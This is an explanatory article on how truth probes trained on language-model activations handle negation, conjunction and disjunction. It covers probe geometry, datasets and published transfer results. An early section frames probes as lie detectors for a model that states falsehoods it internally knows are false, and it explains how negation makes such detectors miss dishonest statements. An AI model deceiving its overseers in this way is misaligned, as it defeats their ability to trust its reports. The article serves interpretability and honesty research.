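# How Language Models' Internal Truth Representations Handle Negation, Conjunction and Other Logical Structure

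## Negation, connectives and the probes used to read truth

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes can often tell whether a sentence is true, but many make errors on sentences containing "not". A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" may classify new sentences of the same form almost without error and still label "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked the negated city sentences almost perfectly backwards, with false sentences above true ones, while probes from the middle layers ranked them correctly.

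The early-layer probes had evidently picked up a feature that correlates positively with truth in plain sentences and negatively in negated ones. This failure raises the broader question of whether a model works out the truth of a complex statement from the truth of its parts, as elementary logic prescribes, or uses some other method when it succeeds.

The failure on negation matters to anyone who wants to know what a model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who reported early failures of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, start from the fact that models state falsehoods with great conviction. One remedy would be to read a model's beliefs directly from its internal state. Asking the model is no substitute, because its reply is also text fitted to its training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six base models, which have learned only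 to continue text, and their assistant versions on true and false statements, some of them negated. Probes recovered the truth at or near the maximum score in every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers.

Misreading negated sentences matters more when probes are used to detect lies. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) cites a definition of a lie as a false statement that a model outputs despite knowing the truth. To catch such lies, a detector has to compare the output with the model's internal representation of whether it is true. If the probe's reading of that representation flips whenever a sentence contains "not", the detector will flag honest denials and miss dishonest ones.

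### Truth values and polarity

A statement's truth value is either true or false. The words "not", "and" and "or" form new statements from existing ones. In elementary logic they are truth-functional, meaning that the truth value of the whole depends only on the truth values of its parts. A truth table lists the truth value of the whole for every combination of truth values of the parts.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
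|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

"Or" is inclusive here, so "A or B" is true when both parts are true. Many ordinary connectives, such as "because", have no truth table. "Paris is in France because Berlin is in Germany" is false even though both parts are true, but other "because" sentences with two true parts are true. The truth values of the parts therefore don't determine whether the whole sentence is true.

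Truth-functional composition means computing a compound statement's truth value from its connective and the truth values of its parts. Negation is the simplest case because it only reverses the truth value of a single statement. Levinstein and Herrmann had another reason to test negation first, which is that formal theories of belief usually assume that anyone with a degree of belief in A also has one in not-A, and the two should be consistent. A measurement that gives unrelated or conflicting values for A and not-A is hard to interpret as a measurement of belief.

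Polarity is the property of being affirmative or negated. It is independent of truth, so there are four kinds of statement.

| Statement | Polarity | Do city and country belong together? | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | affirmative | yes | true |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | affirmative | no | false |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | negated | no | true |
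| The city of Paris is not in France. | negated | yes | false |

Removing the negation from a negated statement leaves its core statement. For example, the core statement of "Paris is not in Australia" is "Paris is in Australia". The third column of the table gives the core statement's truth value, which matches the last column for both affirmative statements and differs for both negated ones. A probe that responded only to whether the city is in the country would therefore classify every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated sentence incorrectly. Collecting more affirmative sentences would not reveal this flaw.

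### Which activation a probe reads

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its results to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it holds 4,096 numbers per token. The probing studies mostly use "activation" to mean the residual stream at one token after one layer.

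Information moves between tokens through attention, which copies it from one token's residual stream into another's at each layer. In models of this type, attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "Paris" in "The city of Paris is not in Australia." is therefore the same as it would be without the "not". Only the last tokens can draw on the complete statement, so the probing studies read the activation at one of those.

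A probe can read the activation at a statement's last word or at its full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both, saw little difference and chose the last word. Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, preferred the full stop on the basis of an experiment. They gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they reran the prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. As expected, replacing activations at the city's name moved the answer, and so did replacing them at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Replacing activations at the statement's last word and full stop also moved it. This showed that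 those activations carry information about the whole statement that affects the answer, and Marks and Tegmark took this information to be the statement's truth.

They also noticed that activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all sentences ending in "China" close together whether true or false. Reading activations at the full stop avoids this problem because the full stop is the same token in every sentence. However, in LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the effect at the full stop appeared for city sentences but not for sentences about Spanish vocabulary.

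The choice of layer is harder to justify, and practice varies. Marks and Tegmark mostly used layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer, so they could see that the reversal on negated sentences appeared at some layers and not others.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products. Write $h$ for the activation, $\mu$ for the average activation in the training set and $w$ for the list of weights. The version that Poulis and colleagues use is

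$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression adjusts the weights step by step so that the outputs approach the labels, 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The resulting $w$ is itself a list of 4,096 numbers, so it defines a direction in the space of possible activations, called a truth direction. The further an activation lies along this direction, the closer the probe's output $p$ is to 1. Reversing the sign of $w$ turns every $p$ into $1 - p$.

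Marks and Tegmark propose a simpler recipe with no step-by-step fitting. Average the activations of the true statements ($\mu^+$), average those of the false ones ($\mu^-$), and take the difference:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the centred activation, the activation minus the average. They call this a mass-mean probe.

Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. Suppose activations had only two numbers, that truth shifted them along $(1, 0)$, and that the topic of the sentence shifted them by large random amounts along $(1, 1)$. The difference of means recovers $(1, 0)$, since topic averages out. Logistic regression finds a direction close to $(1, -1)$, where the influence of topic cancels and the two classes separate cleanly. It therefore classifies this data better, even though its direction is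 about 45 degrees away from the one along which truth varies. When the test sentences come from the same dataset as the training sentences, Marks and Tegmark get the same benefit by adding a correction to their probe, $p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta^T \Sigma^{-1} x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. On other datasets they use $\theta$ without the correction, because the activations may vary differently there.

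In either case the method returns one direction, which depends on the training sentences. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) attribute the trouble with "not" to the presence of two relevant directions, a general truth direction (t_G) and a polarity-sensitive one (t_P) that sorts negated statements the opposite way from affirmative ones.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe labels correctly, usually with 0.5 as the cutoff between "true" and "false". On a new kind of sentence it can mislead, because all the scores may drift up or down together while their order stays informative. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, and for a small sample one can compute it by counting pairs. Take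 three probes, each tested on two true and two false statements:

| Probe | Scores of the true statements | Scores of the false statements | Accuracy at cutoff 0.5 | Pairs with the true statement on top | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 50% | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Q | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.3 | 50% | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.8 | 50% | 0 of 4 | 0 |

All three probes label half the statements correctly, as guessing would. But P ranks the statements perfectly and only needs a higher cutoff, while Q's ranking is useless. R ranks every true statement below every false one, which a probe can't do consistently on a large sample without information about which statements are true. Reversing the sign of R's weights would raise its AUROC to 1.

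A score of 0.5 means that the probe's ranking carries no information about truth, while a score near 0 means that it carries a lot of information but ranks false sentences above true ones. Poulis and colleagues' probes from layers 4 to 10 scored near 0 on negated sentences. Flipping these probes would correct the ranking of negated sentences but reverse the correct ranking of affirmative ones, so it helps only if each sentence's polarity is already known. A score of 0.5 shows that the probe's direction doesn't separate true sentences from false ones, but the activations may still separate them along another direction.

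### The standard datasets

Many of the experiments on negation and connectives use sentences that Marks and Tegmark generated from templates, or close variants of them. The facts are deliberately easy, so that a failure points to a problem with the probe or the representation rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

| Dataset | Statements | Example | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
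| neg_cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true |
| sp_en_trans | 354 | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | false |
| neg_sp_en_trans | 354 | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | true |
| larger_than | 1,980 | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| smaller_than | 1,980 | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true |
| cities_cities_conj | 1,500 | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and that the city of Osaka is in Peru. | false |
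| cities_cities_disj | 1,500 | It is the case either that the city of Lyon is in France or that the city of Osaka is in Peru. | true |

Marks and Tegmark designed parts of their datasets to guard against shortcuts. In the false city sentences, they drew each wrong country as often as it occurs in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so both halves are true in half of the sentences and the labels balance. In the disjunctions, each half is true with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.29, which balances those labels in the same way. However, a probe that reported the truth of the first half and ignored the second would still be right about 79% of the time on either set, so an accuracy in the seventies on conjunctions is not evidence that a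 probe combines the truth of both halves.

The negated sets also help separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the log probability the model assigns to the text is 0.85 for the plain city sentences and −0.63 for the negated ones. For the Spanish sentences, the correlations are 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that tracked text probability would therefore reverse its labels on negated sentences, as would a probe that tracked whether the city and country match. To test whether probes track text probability, Marks and Tegmark trained some on an extra dataset called "likely", made of non-factual text that ends in either a very probable or an improbable token. These probes did well on the plain Spanish sentences but worse than chance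 on datasets where probable text tends to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better on average, so they detected more than plausibility.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone can predict truth labels, using classifiers trained only on the words and short word sequences of each sentence, with no access to a model. On most of the truth datasets, such a classifier does little better than chance. Wording also cannot explain why probes trained on cities and neg_cities together transfer to neg_sp_en_trans. With the same training and test data, the classifier's accuracy is 0.50, while the mass-mean probes of Marks and Tegmark reach 0.96 on LLaMA-2-13B and 0.99 on LLaMA-2-70B.

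In the number datasets, the two numbers always differ, so "x is smaller than y" is true exactly when "x is larger than y" is false. The two datasets therefore behave like a set of statements and their negations, though neither uses the word "not". A wording classifier trained on larger_than and tested on smaller_than scores 0.00, getting every sentence wrong. It needs only to learn that a high number word at the start and a low one at the end go with "true", and the new template reverses that rule. The published probes score 0.07 on LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 on LLaMA-2-70B for the same transfer. A probe that had picked up only the sizes of the two numbers would also produce a near-total reversal like the 0.07.

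## What a truth representation would need in order to handle "not", "and" and "or"

Two directions in activation space are enough to reproduce both the successes and the reversals of probes on negated sentences. Let $\tau$ be a statement's truth value, coded as +1 for true and −1 for false, and let $s$ be its polarity, coded as +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. In the model that Bürger and colleagues proposed, a centred activation $x$ is, apart from noise,

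$$x = \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P.$$

Here $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-sensitive one.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $s$ | Centred activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | $-t_G + t_P$ |

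The formula has no term for polarity alone because centring removes it. Before centring, negated sentences as a group are offset from affirmative ones along a negation direction that carries no information about truth. Before fitting this model to Qwen3-32B, *Social Priors* (2026) subtracted the mean of each set of statements, so that plain and negated city sentences were each centred on zero. If each set is half true and half false, this removes the offset between the sets and leaves only the effects of truth.

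The term "polarity direction" has two meanings in this literature. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for a negation direction, fitted to the polarity labels. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, uses it for $t_P$. As a truth probe, a pure negation direction gives an AUROC of 0.5 within either polarity, while $t_P$ gives 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones.

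In the table, truth varies along $t_A = t_G + t_P$ among affirmative statements and along $t_N = t_G - t_P$ among negated ones, so $t_G$ is half the sum of $t_A$ and $t_N$, and $t_P$ is half their difference. Vicidomini estimates $t_G$ and $t_P$ this way, up to scale, from the average activations of the four groups.

### When a probe trained on plain sentences reverses

A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements returns a multiple of $t_A$ as its direction. Suppose that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are orthogonal and have lengths $g$ and $p$. A true affirmative statement then scores

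$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = g^2 + p^2,$$

and a true negated statement scores

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = g^2 - p^2.$$

False statements get the same scores with the sign reversed. Among negated statements, the probe therefore ranks true ones above false ones if $g > p$, performs at chance if $g = p$, and ranks false ones above true ones if $g < p$.

| $g$ | $p$ | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | Cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ | Result on negated statements |
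|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | chance |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | −0.6 | reversed |

In the last row, $t_A$ is $(1, 2)$ and $t_N$ is $(1, -2)$. Their dot product is $1 - 4 = -3$ and each has length $\sqrt{5}$, so the cosine is $-3/5$. The first and last rows have the same score on affirmative statements, so a test on affirmative statements cannot distinguish a probe that will transfer to negated statements from one that will reverse on them.

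If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are not orthogonal, the affirmative score changes but the negated one is still $g^2 - p^2$, because the cross terms cancel. Real activations scatter around the four group averages, which blurs the boundaries between the three cases. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between $t_A$ and $t_N$, and the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones.

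Marks and Tegmark had earlier made a similar argument in words. They imagined one feature that correlates with truth in two datasets and another that correlates with truth in the first dataset but with falsehood in the second. If only the first feature varies strongly, true and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets. If only the second does, they separate in opposite directions, and if both do, the directions of separation in the two datasets can lie at an angle to each other. They concluded that training on both datasets together should help, even though the second only adds "not" to the sentences of the first.

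Whether a mass-mean probe handles negation depends on how much of its training data is negated. If a share $q$ of the training statements is affirmative, and each polarity has equal numbers of true and false statements, the probe's direction is proportional to $t_G + (2q-1)\,t_P$. At $q = 0.5$ the second term is zero and the probe recovers $t_G$. A true negated statement scores $g^2 - (2q-1)p^2$. With $g = 1$ and $p = 2$, this score is positive only if $q$ is below 0.625, so more than 37.5% of the training statements must be negated. Logistic regression is less sensitive to the mix. On noiseless data it converges to the direction with the widest margin between true and false statements, which is $t_G$ for any mix containing all four kinds of statement.

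### The core-truth reading of $t_P$

The product $\tau s$ is the truth value of the core statement, since a negated statement and its core always have opposite truth values. For "Paris is not in Australia", $\tau = +1$ and $s = -1$. The product is −1, and "Paris is in Australia" is indeed false. Writing $c$ for the truth of the core statement gives

$$x = \tau\, t_G + c\, t_P.$$

On this reading, the activation at the end of a negated sentence encodes two truth values, that of the whole sentence along $t_G$ and that of the part inside the negation along $t_P$.

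*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used sentences that place a city in a country, in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without negation. It looked for the directions in Llama-2's activations that best separated the versions. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether the un-negated proposition was true, and the third separated negated statements from un-negated ones. The three directions were orthogonal.

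Calling $t_P$ a representation of core truth is still an interpretation, because other properties coincide with core truth in such sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggested one such property, "close association", like that between Beijing and China. Adding "not" doesn't change how closely the terms are associated, so a representation of close association would produce the same signs as one of core truth. A core statement like "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could distinguish the two, because it is false but its terms are closely associated.

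The order in which the directions appear is also inconclusive. Poulis and colleagues found $t_P$ ahead of $t_G$ at layer 7, with about 0.38 of the truth-related variance against about 0.1. We would expect this order if a model evaluated the core statement first and then applied the negation, but also if it represented association first and truth later.

### Why negation needs a nonlinear step

Suppose a model has computed whether the core statement is true ($C$) and whether the sentence is negated ($N$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

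| Core statement true? ($C$) | Negated? ($N$) | Whole statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the exclusive or of the first two (XOR, written $C \oplus N$), which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. No weighted sum with a cutoff can produce it. Such a rule would need weights $u$ and $v$ and a constant $b$ that make $uC + vN + b$ positive in the two middle rows and zero or negative in the other two. The middle rows require $u + b > 0$ and $v + b > 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2b > 0$. The first and last rows require $b \le 0$ and $u + v + b \le 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2b \le 0$, a contradiction.

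In the ±1 coding the same fact is $\tau = c\,s$, a product of two quantities where a linear function could only add them. If a linear probe reads the truth of both affirmative and negated statements along one direction, some nonlinear step in the model must have put that information there. One simple nonlinear unit is enough:

$$C \oplus N = C + N - 2\max(0,\; C + N - 1).$$

The unit outputs 1 only when the core statement is true and the sentence is negated. Subtracting twice that output corrects the sum in the last row. Transformer layers contain many nonlinear units, so they can easily do this computation.

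The argument doesn't show where the step occurs, or that the model ever judges the core statement separately. In "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the "not" comes before the country, so it can affect how the model processes "Australia" before the model has judged "Paris is in Australia". We also can't tell from the geometry which quantity the model derived from which. Truth, core truth and polarity are each the product of the other two, so three orthogonal directions like those in Llama-2 would look the same whichever two came first.

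Interventions can provide more evidence about order. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) applied the same multiplication to a task in which a model reads an assumption and decides whether a claim must be true, must be false or is undetermined. For example, if the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" must be false. They coded each sentence's polarity as +1 or −1 and multiplied the two, so +1 means agreement and −1 means disagreement. They then multiplied the result by 1 if the sentences describe the same event and by 0 if they don't, so 0 means "undetermined".

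To test whether models hold these quantities, Doan and colleagues learned a 64-dimensional part of the activation for each one and replaced it with the same part from another prompt. They counted how often the answer changed to the one the algebra predicts, and reported the worst result among several control conditions. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the claim's polarity worked in 88.1% of cases at the claim's last token but in only 13.3% at the token where the answer forms. Swapping the product of the two polarities worked in 99.9% and 99.3% of cases at the same two tokens. The success rate fell for the separate polarity but stayed high for the product, as one would expect if the model combined the two polarities along the way.

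However, when the events match, the product is the same as the answer "true" or "false", so the experiment could not distinguish the two. The learned part also did not transfer properly from prompts with non-matching events. Doan and colleagues do not claim that the models literally multiply.

### "And", "or" and "exactly one"

Conjunction and disjunction are easier. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 1 if the corresponding half of the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Then $A + B$ is the number of true halves. An "and" sentence is true when this sum is 2, and an "or" sentence is true when it is at least 1.

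| Number of true parts | A and B | A or B | Exactly one of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false |

If true counts as 1 and false as 0, "and" is true when the sum of two statements' values exceeds 1.5, and "or" is true when it exceeds 0.5. Both use the same direction and differ only in the cutoff. "Exactly one" requires the sum to lie between the two cutoffs. This is XOR, which no single cutoff on any weighted sum can compute. Likewise, "at least two of these five" needs one cutoff, while "exactly two of these five" needs two.

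Even a rule that has to serve "and" and "or" sentences alike can remain linear. Let $K$ be 0 if the connective is "and" and 1 if it is "or". The compound is true exactly when

$$A + B + K > 1.5,$$

because an "or" lowers the number of true parts required from two to one. The connective only shifts the cutoff, whereas "not" reverses the direction in which the evidence counts. A representation built entirely from sums could therefore cope with a mixture of conjunctions and disjunctions but not with a mixture of affirmative and negated statements.

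This also makes success on conjunctions weaker evidence that the model combines truth values than it appears. If the truth values of both halves are readable at the end of the sentence, a probe trained on conjunctions can add them itself. Even the number of true parts alone is enough to rank true conjunctions above false ones, and true disjunctions above false ones.

The argument assumes that the truth of each part takes two well-separated values. A reader of a post by Marks pointed out that it can fail when the values are graded. Suppose each part counts as true when its signal exceeds 0.5, and the signals range evenly from 0 to 1. Two barely true parts at 0.51 add up to 1.02, while a true part at 1.0 and a false one at 0.4 add up to 1.4. No cutoff on the sum can accept the first pair as both true and reject the second, and other weights fail on other examples. Marks agreed, but expected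 real activations to cluster around a typical "true" value and a typical "false" value. That is plausible for the easy facts in the standard datasets, but less so for facts that a model has only partly learned.

### Marks's experiments on XORs of arbitrary features

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) came out of a disagreement with Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Shah had argued that when a model linearly represents two features, meaning only that some linear probe can read each one accurately, it may also represent their XOR, even where it has no obvious use for it. Marks thought this very unlikely and set out to refute it.

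Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of the plain and negated city sentences and trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the full stop. Each sentence had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Probes could read the XOR of every pair with near-perfect accuracy, even "Alice" XOR "not", which no text would plausibly require the model to know. The XOR of truth and "not" is core truth, meaning whether the sentence would be true without the "not". Probes could still read it after Marks subtracted the plain sentences' mean activation from each plain sentence and the negated sentences' mean from each negated one, which prevents a linear probe from reading whether "not" is present.

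To check whether activations with thousands of dimensions might contain almost any function by accident, Marks shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", since these depend only on which words are present, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%. An "or" rule already achieves that, because "or" and XOR agree in three of the four cases. Training therefore produced the XORs in the intact model, but other models may not have them. One reader who tried a similar test on another model reported over 90% on each feature separately but at most 75% on their XOR.

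The main consequence for probes is a new way to fail when a feature absent from the training data appears. Suppose a probe learns feature $a$ from data in which feature $b$ is always absent. There $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical, so the probe learns the sum of their directions, $v_a + v_{a \oplus b}$. If the two directions are orthogonal and equally strong, their contributions cancel once $b$ is present, and accuracy falls to 50%. With truth as $a$ and negation as $b$, this is the case $g = p$ above. But Marks's argument applies to every feature that stays constant in the training data, including topic, language and speaker. A direction $t_G$ estimated from balanced English sentences generalizes across polarity but may still include a component that reverses in French.

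Linear probes often transfer to new data, which they would hardly ever do if all such components were strong. A truth probe that Marks trained on "Alice:" sentences worked well on "Bob:" sentences, but one trained on plain sentences did much worse on negated ones. The strength of the components seems to explain the difference. The model's activations varied most along the direction for "not" and third most along the one for "Alice", but their XOR became visible only from the sixth direction onwards. A commenter noted that if $v_a$ is twice as strong as $v_{a \oplus b}$, the probe still classifies every case correctly when $b$ changes, only with less confidence. The drop in score from 5 to 3 in the first row of the table of regimes shows the same effect.

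The replies offered two explanations for why models represent XORs. The first is that XORs are by-products. A model may compute $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, perhaps because the same components handle both features, and a probe can exploit any systematic difference. Marks gave most weight to another by-product explanation, in which a probe reconstructs the XOR from many features that each correlate slightly with "$a$ and $b$". The second explanation is that XORs are useful, at least sometimes. One commenter remarked that an XOR with the presence of "not" might be exactly what a model needs to capture the effect of "not".

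For truth and negation, the second view has an advantage. If $t_P$ were only a slight difference between how a model computes truth in plain and in negated sentences, it would be short compared with $t_G$, and probes trained on plain sentences would still work on negated ones. For a probe's outputs to reverse on negated sentences, $t_P$ must be longer than $t_G$. That is hard to explain as interference, but it would be expected if the model has evaluated the core statement, or the association between its terms, and has not yet fully applied the "not".

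## Probes trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones

In one of the earliest tests of this kind, Levinstein and Herrmann used small neural networks as probes. These can draw curved boundaries between true and false statements, so they are more flexible than a single direction, but they still failed on negation. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had introduced the design earlier in 2023. Each probe passes an activation through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on statements about five topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested it on a sixth to check that it wasn't relying on something specific to one topic.

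Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. They added 10,000 statements about capitals to the original 6,084 and read the activations at layers 52, 56 and 60. For each dataset and layer they took the most accurate of ten probes, so the scores are, if anything, too high. Accuracy on a topic left out of training ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals.

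They then negated statements from two of the topics, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | other plain topics | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | other plain topics | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
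| Negated facts | all plain topics and negated companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | other plain topics | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | other plain topics | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies | all plain topics and negated facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

With only plain statements in training, five of the six scores on negated statements fell below chance, but the reversal was incomplete. Probes that judged the core statement and ignored the negation would have scored about 19% on negated facts at layer 52 (100% minus the 81% on plain facts), and the actual score was 37%. Either the probes reversed on only some of the statements, or the negation also pushed many of their outputs to the same side of the cutoff. AUROC would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison uses accuracy.

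The third and sixth rows look more damaging, because the probes did little better than chance even after training on the plain version of every test statement and several hundred negated statements from the other topic. However, the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data. The previous section's algebra implies that so small a share prevents a reversal in a mass-mean probe only if $t_P$ is at most about 3% longer than $t_G$. The probes here are neural networks, which don't follow that formula, and they gained 12 to 23 percentage points on negated facts, which is a lot for so few examples.

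Training on the plain statements may even have made the probes less accurate on the negated ones. A probe that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true as well. Levinstein and Herrmann may also have chosen the wrong layers. They read the last few because they expected a model to judge truth only after simpler processing, but later studies found that true and false statements separate well around the model's middle layers.

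### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not much beyond it, rather than a representation of truth itself. They compared the probes to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand. Such a classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal, and then call a cow on a beach a camel.

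They list properties that would have served a probe just as well as truth on the original data:

- true and contains no negation
- true and commonly believed
- true and easy to verify online
- true or asserted in textbooks
- true or believed by most Westerners
- believed by some particular person

Negated training statements would eliminate the first of these, and Levinstein and Herrmann expected that adding more of them would produce better probes. They worried more about the rest of the list, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and those are mostly statements that people commonly believe and can look up. Wrong labels add to the problem, because a probe that detects agreement with textbooks may then score higher than one that detects truth. For example, the original data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is questionable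 at best.

However, the property "true and contains no negation" cannot explain the whole pattern. A probe that tracked it would label every negated statement false and so score 50%, which is roughly what the probes scored on negated statements about companies. They scored clearly below 50% on negated facts, so there they must have tracked a property whose correlation with truth reverses under negation, such as the truth of the core statement or a close association between its terms.

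### Training on statements together with their opposites

If a probe's direction contains such a property, training on data where the property doesn't help separate true statements from false ones should remove it. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training one set of probes on plain city sentences and another on both plain and negated city sentences. Adding the negated sentences raised average accuracy on datasets outside the training set. Most of the gain came from the negated Spanish sentences, so the probes may simply have learned to handle "not".

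Marks and Tegmark also compared probes trained on larger_than alone with probes trained on larger_than and smaller_than, and adding smaller_than again improved transfer. With both datasets, the position of the higher number no longer predicts whether a sentence is true, so the probe has to rely on something else. The improvement is harder to attribute to shared wording or subject matter, because neither dataset contains "not" or resembles the test sentences about cities, companies or Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, every type of probe trained on the two number datasets correctly labelled more than 95% of the plain sentences about Spanish words.

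Here each statement and its opposite had equal weight, the mix at which $t_P$ cancels out of a mass-mean probe. This probably explains much of the contrast with the 3% of negated statements in the earlier experiment, although the models, layers and probe types also differed.

Training on opposites did not always help. In LLaMA-2-70B, the mass-mean probe trained on plain and negated cities performed poorly overall, while the one trained on both number sets performed well, and Marks and Tegmark could not say why. To test whether the probes' directions affect the model's answers, they added a probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish sentences and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one it gives for true sentences, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. For mass-mean probes in LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated cities to the training data raised this effect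 from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding smaller_than lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probe more accurate on the same Spanish sentences.

### Transfer in more capable models

Another possible explanation for the failures is that the language model is at fault. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They used four types of probe on eight Llama models: logistic regression, a mass-mean probe, a linear support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between the two classes) and a neural network. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on its negated statements was above 0.5.

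| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues argue from this that the inconsistency comes from the model. They think weaker models represent truth differently in plain and negated statements, more capable models represent it consistently, and a simple probe can find a consistent representation when one exists. To check that the probes were not finding a truth direction that the model lacked, they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the probes on statements about animals. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

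The threshold of 0.5 is a very low bar. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both pass, and scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both fail, although only 0.01 is a reversal. If a model's six scores varied randomly around 0.5, four or more would pass about a third of the time. All six would pass only one time in 64, and all six would fail equally rarely. Llama-2-7B's zero out of six therefore suggests that at least some of its probes were reversed rather than uninformative.

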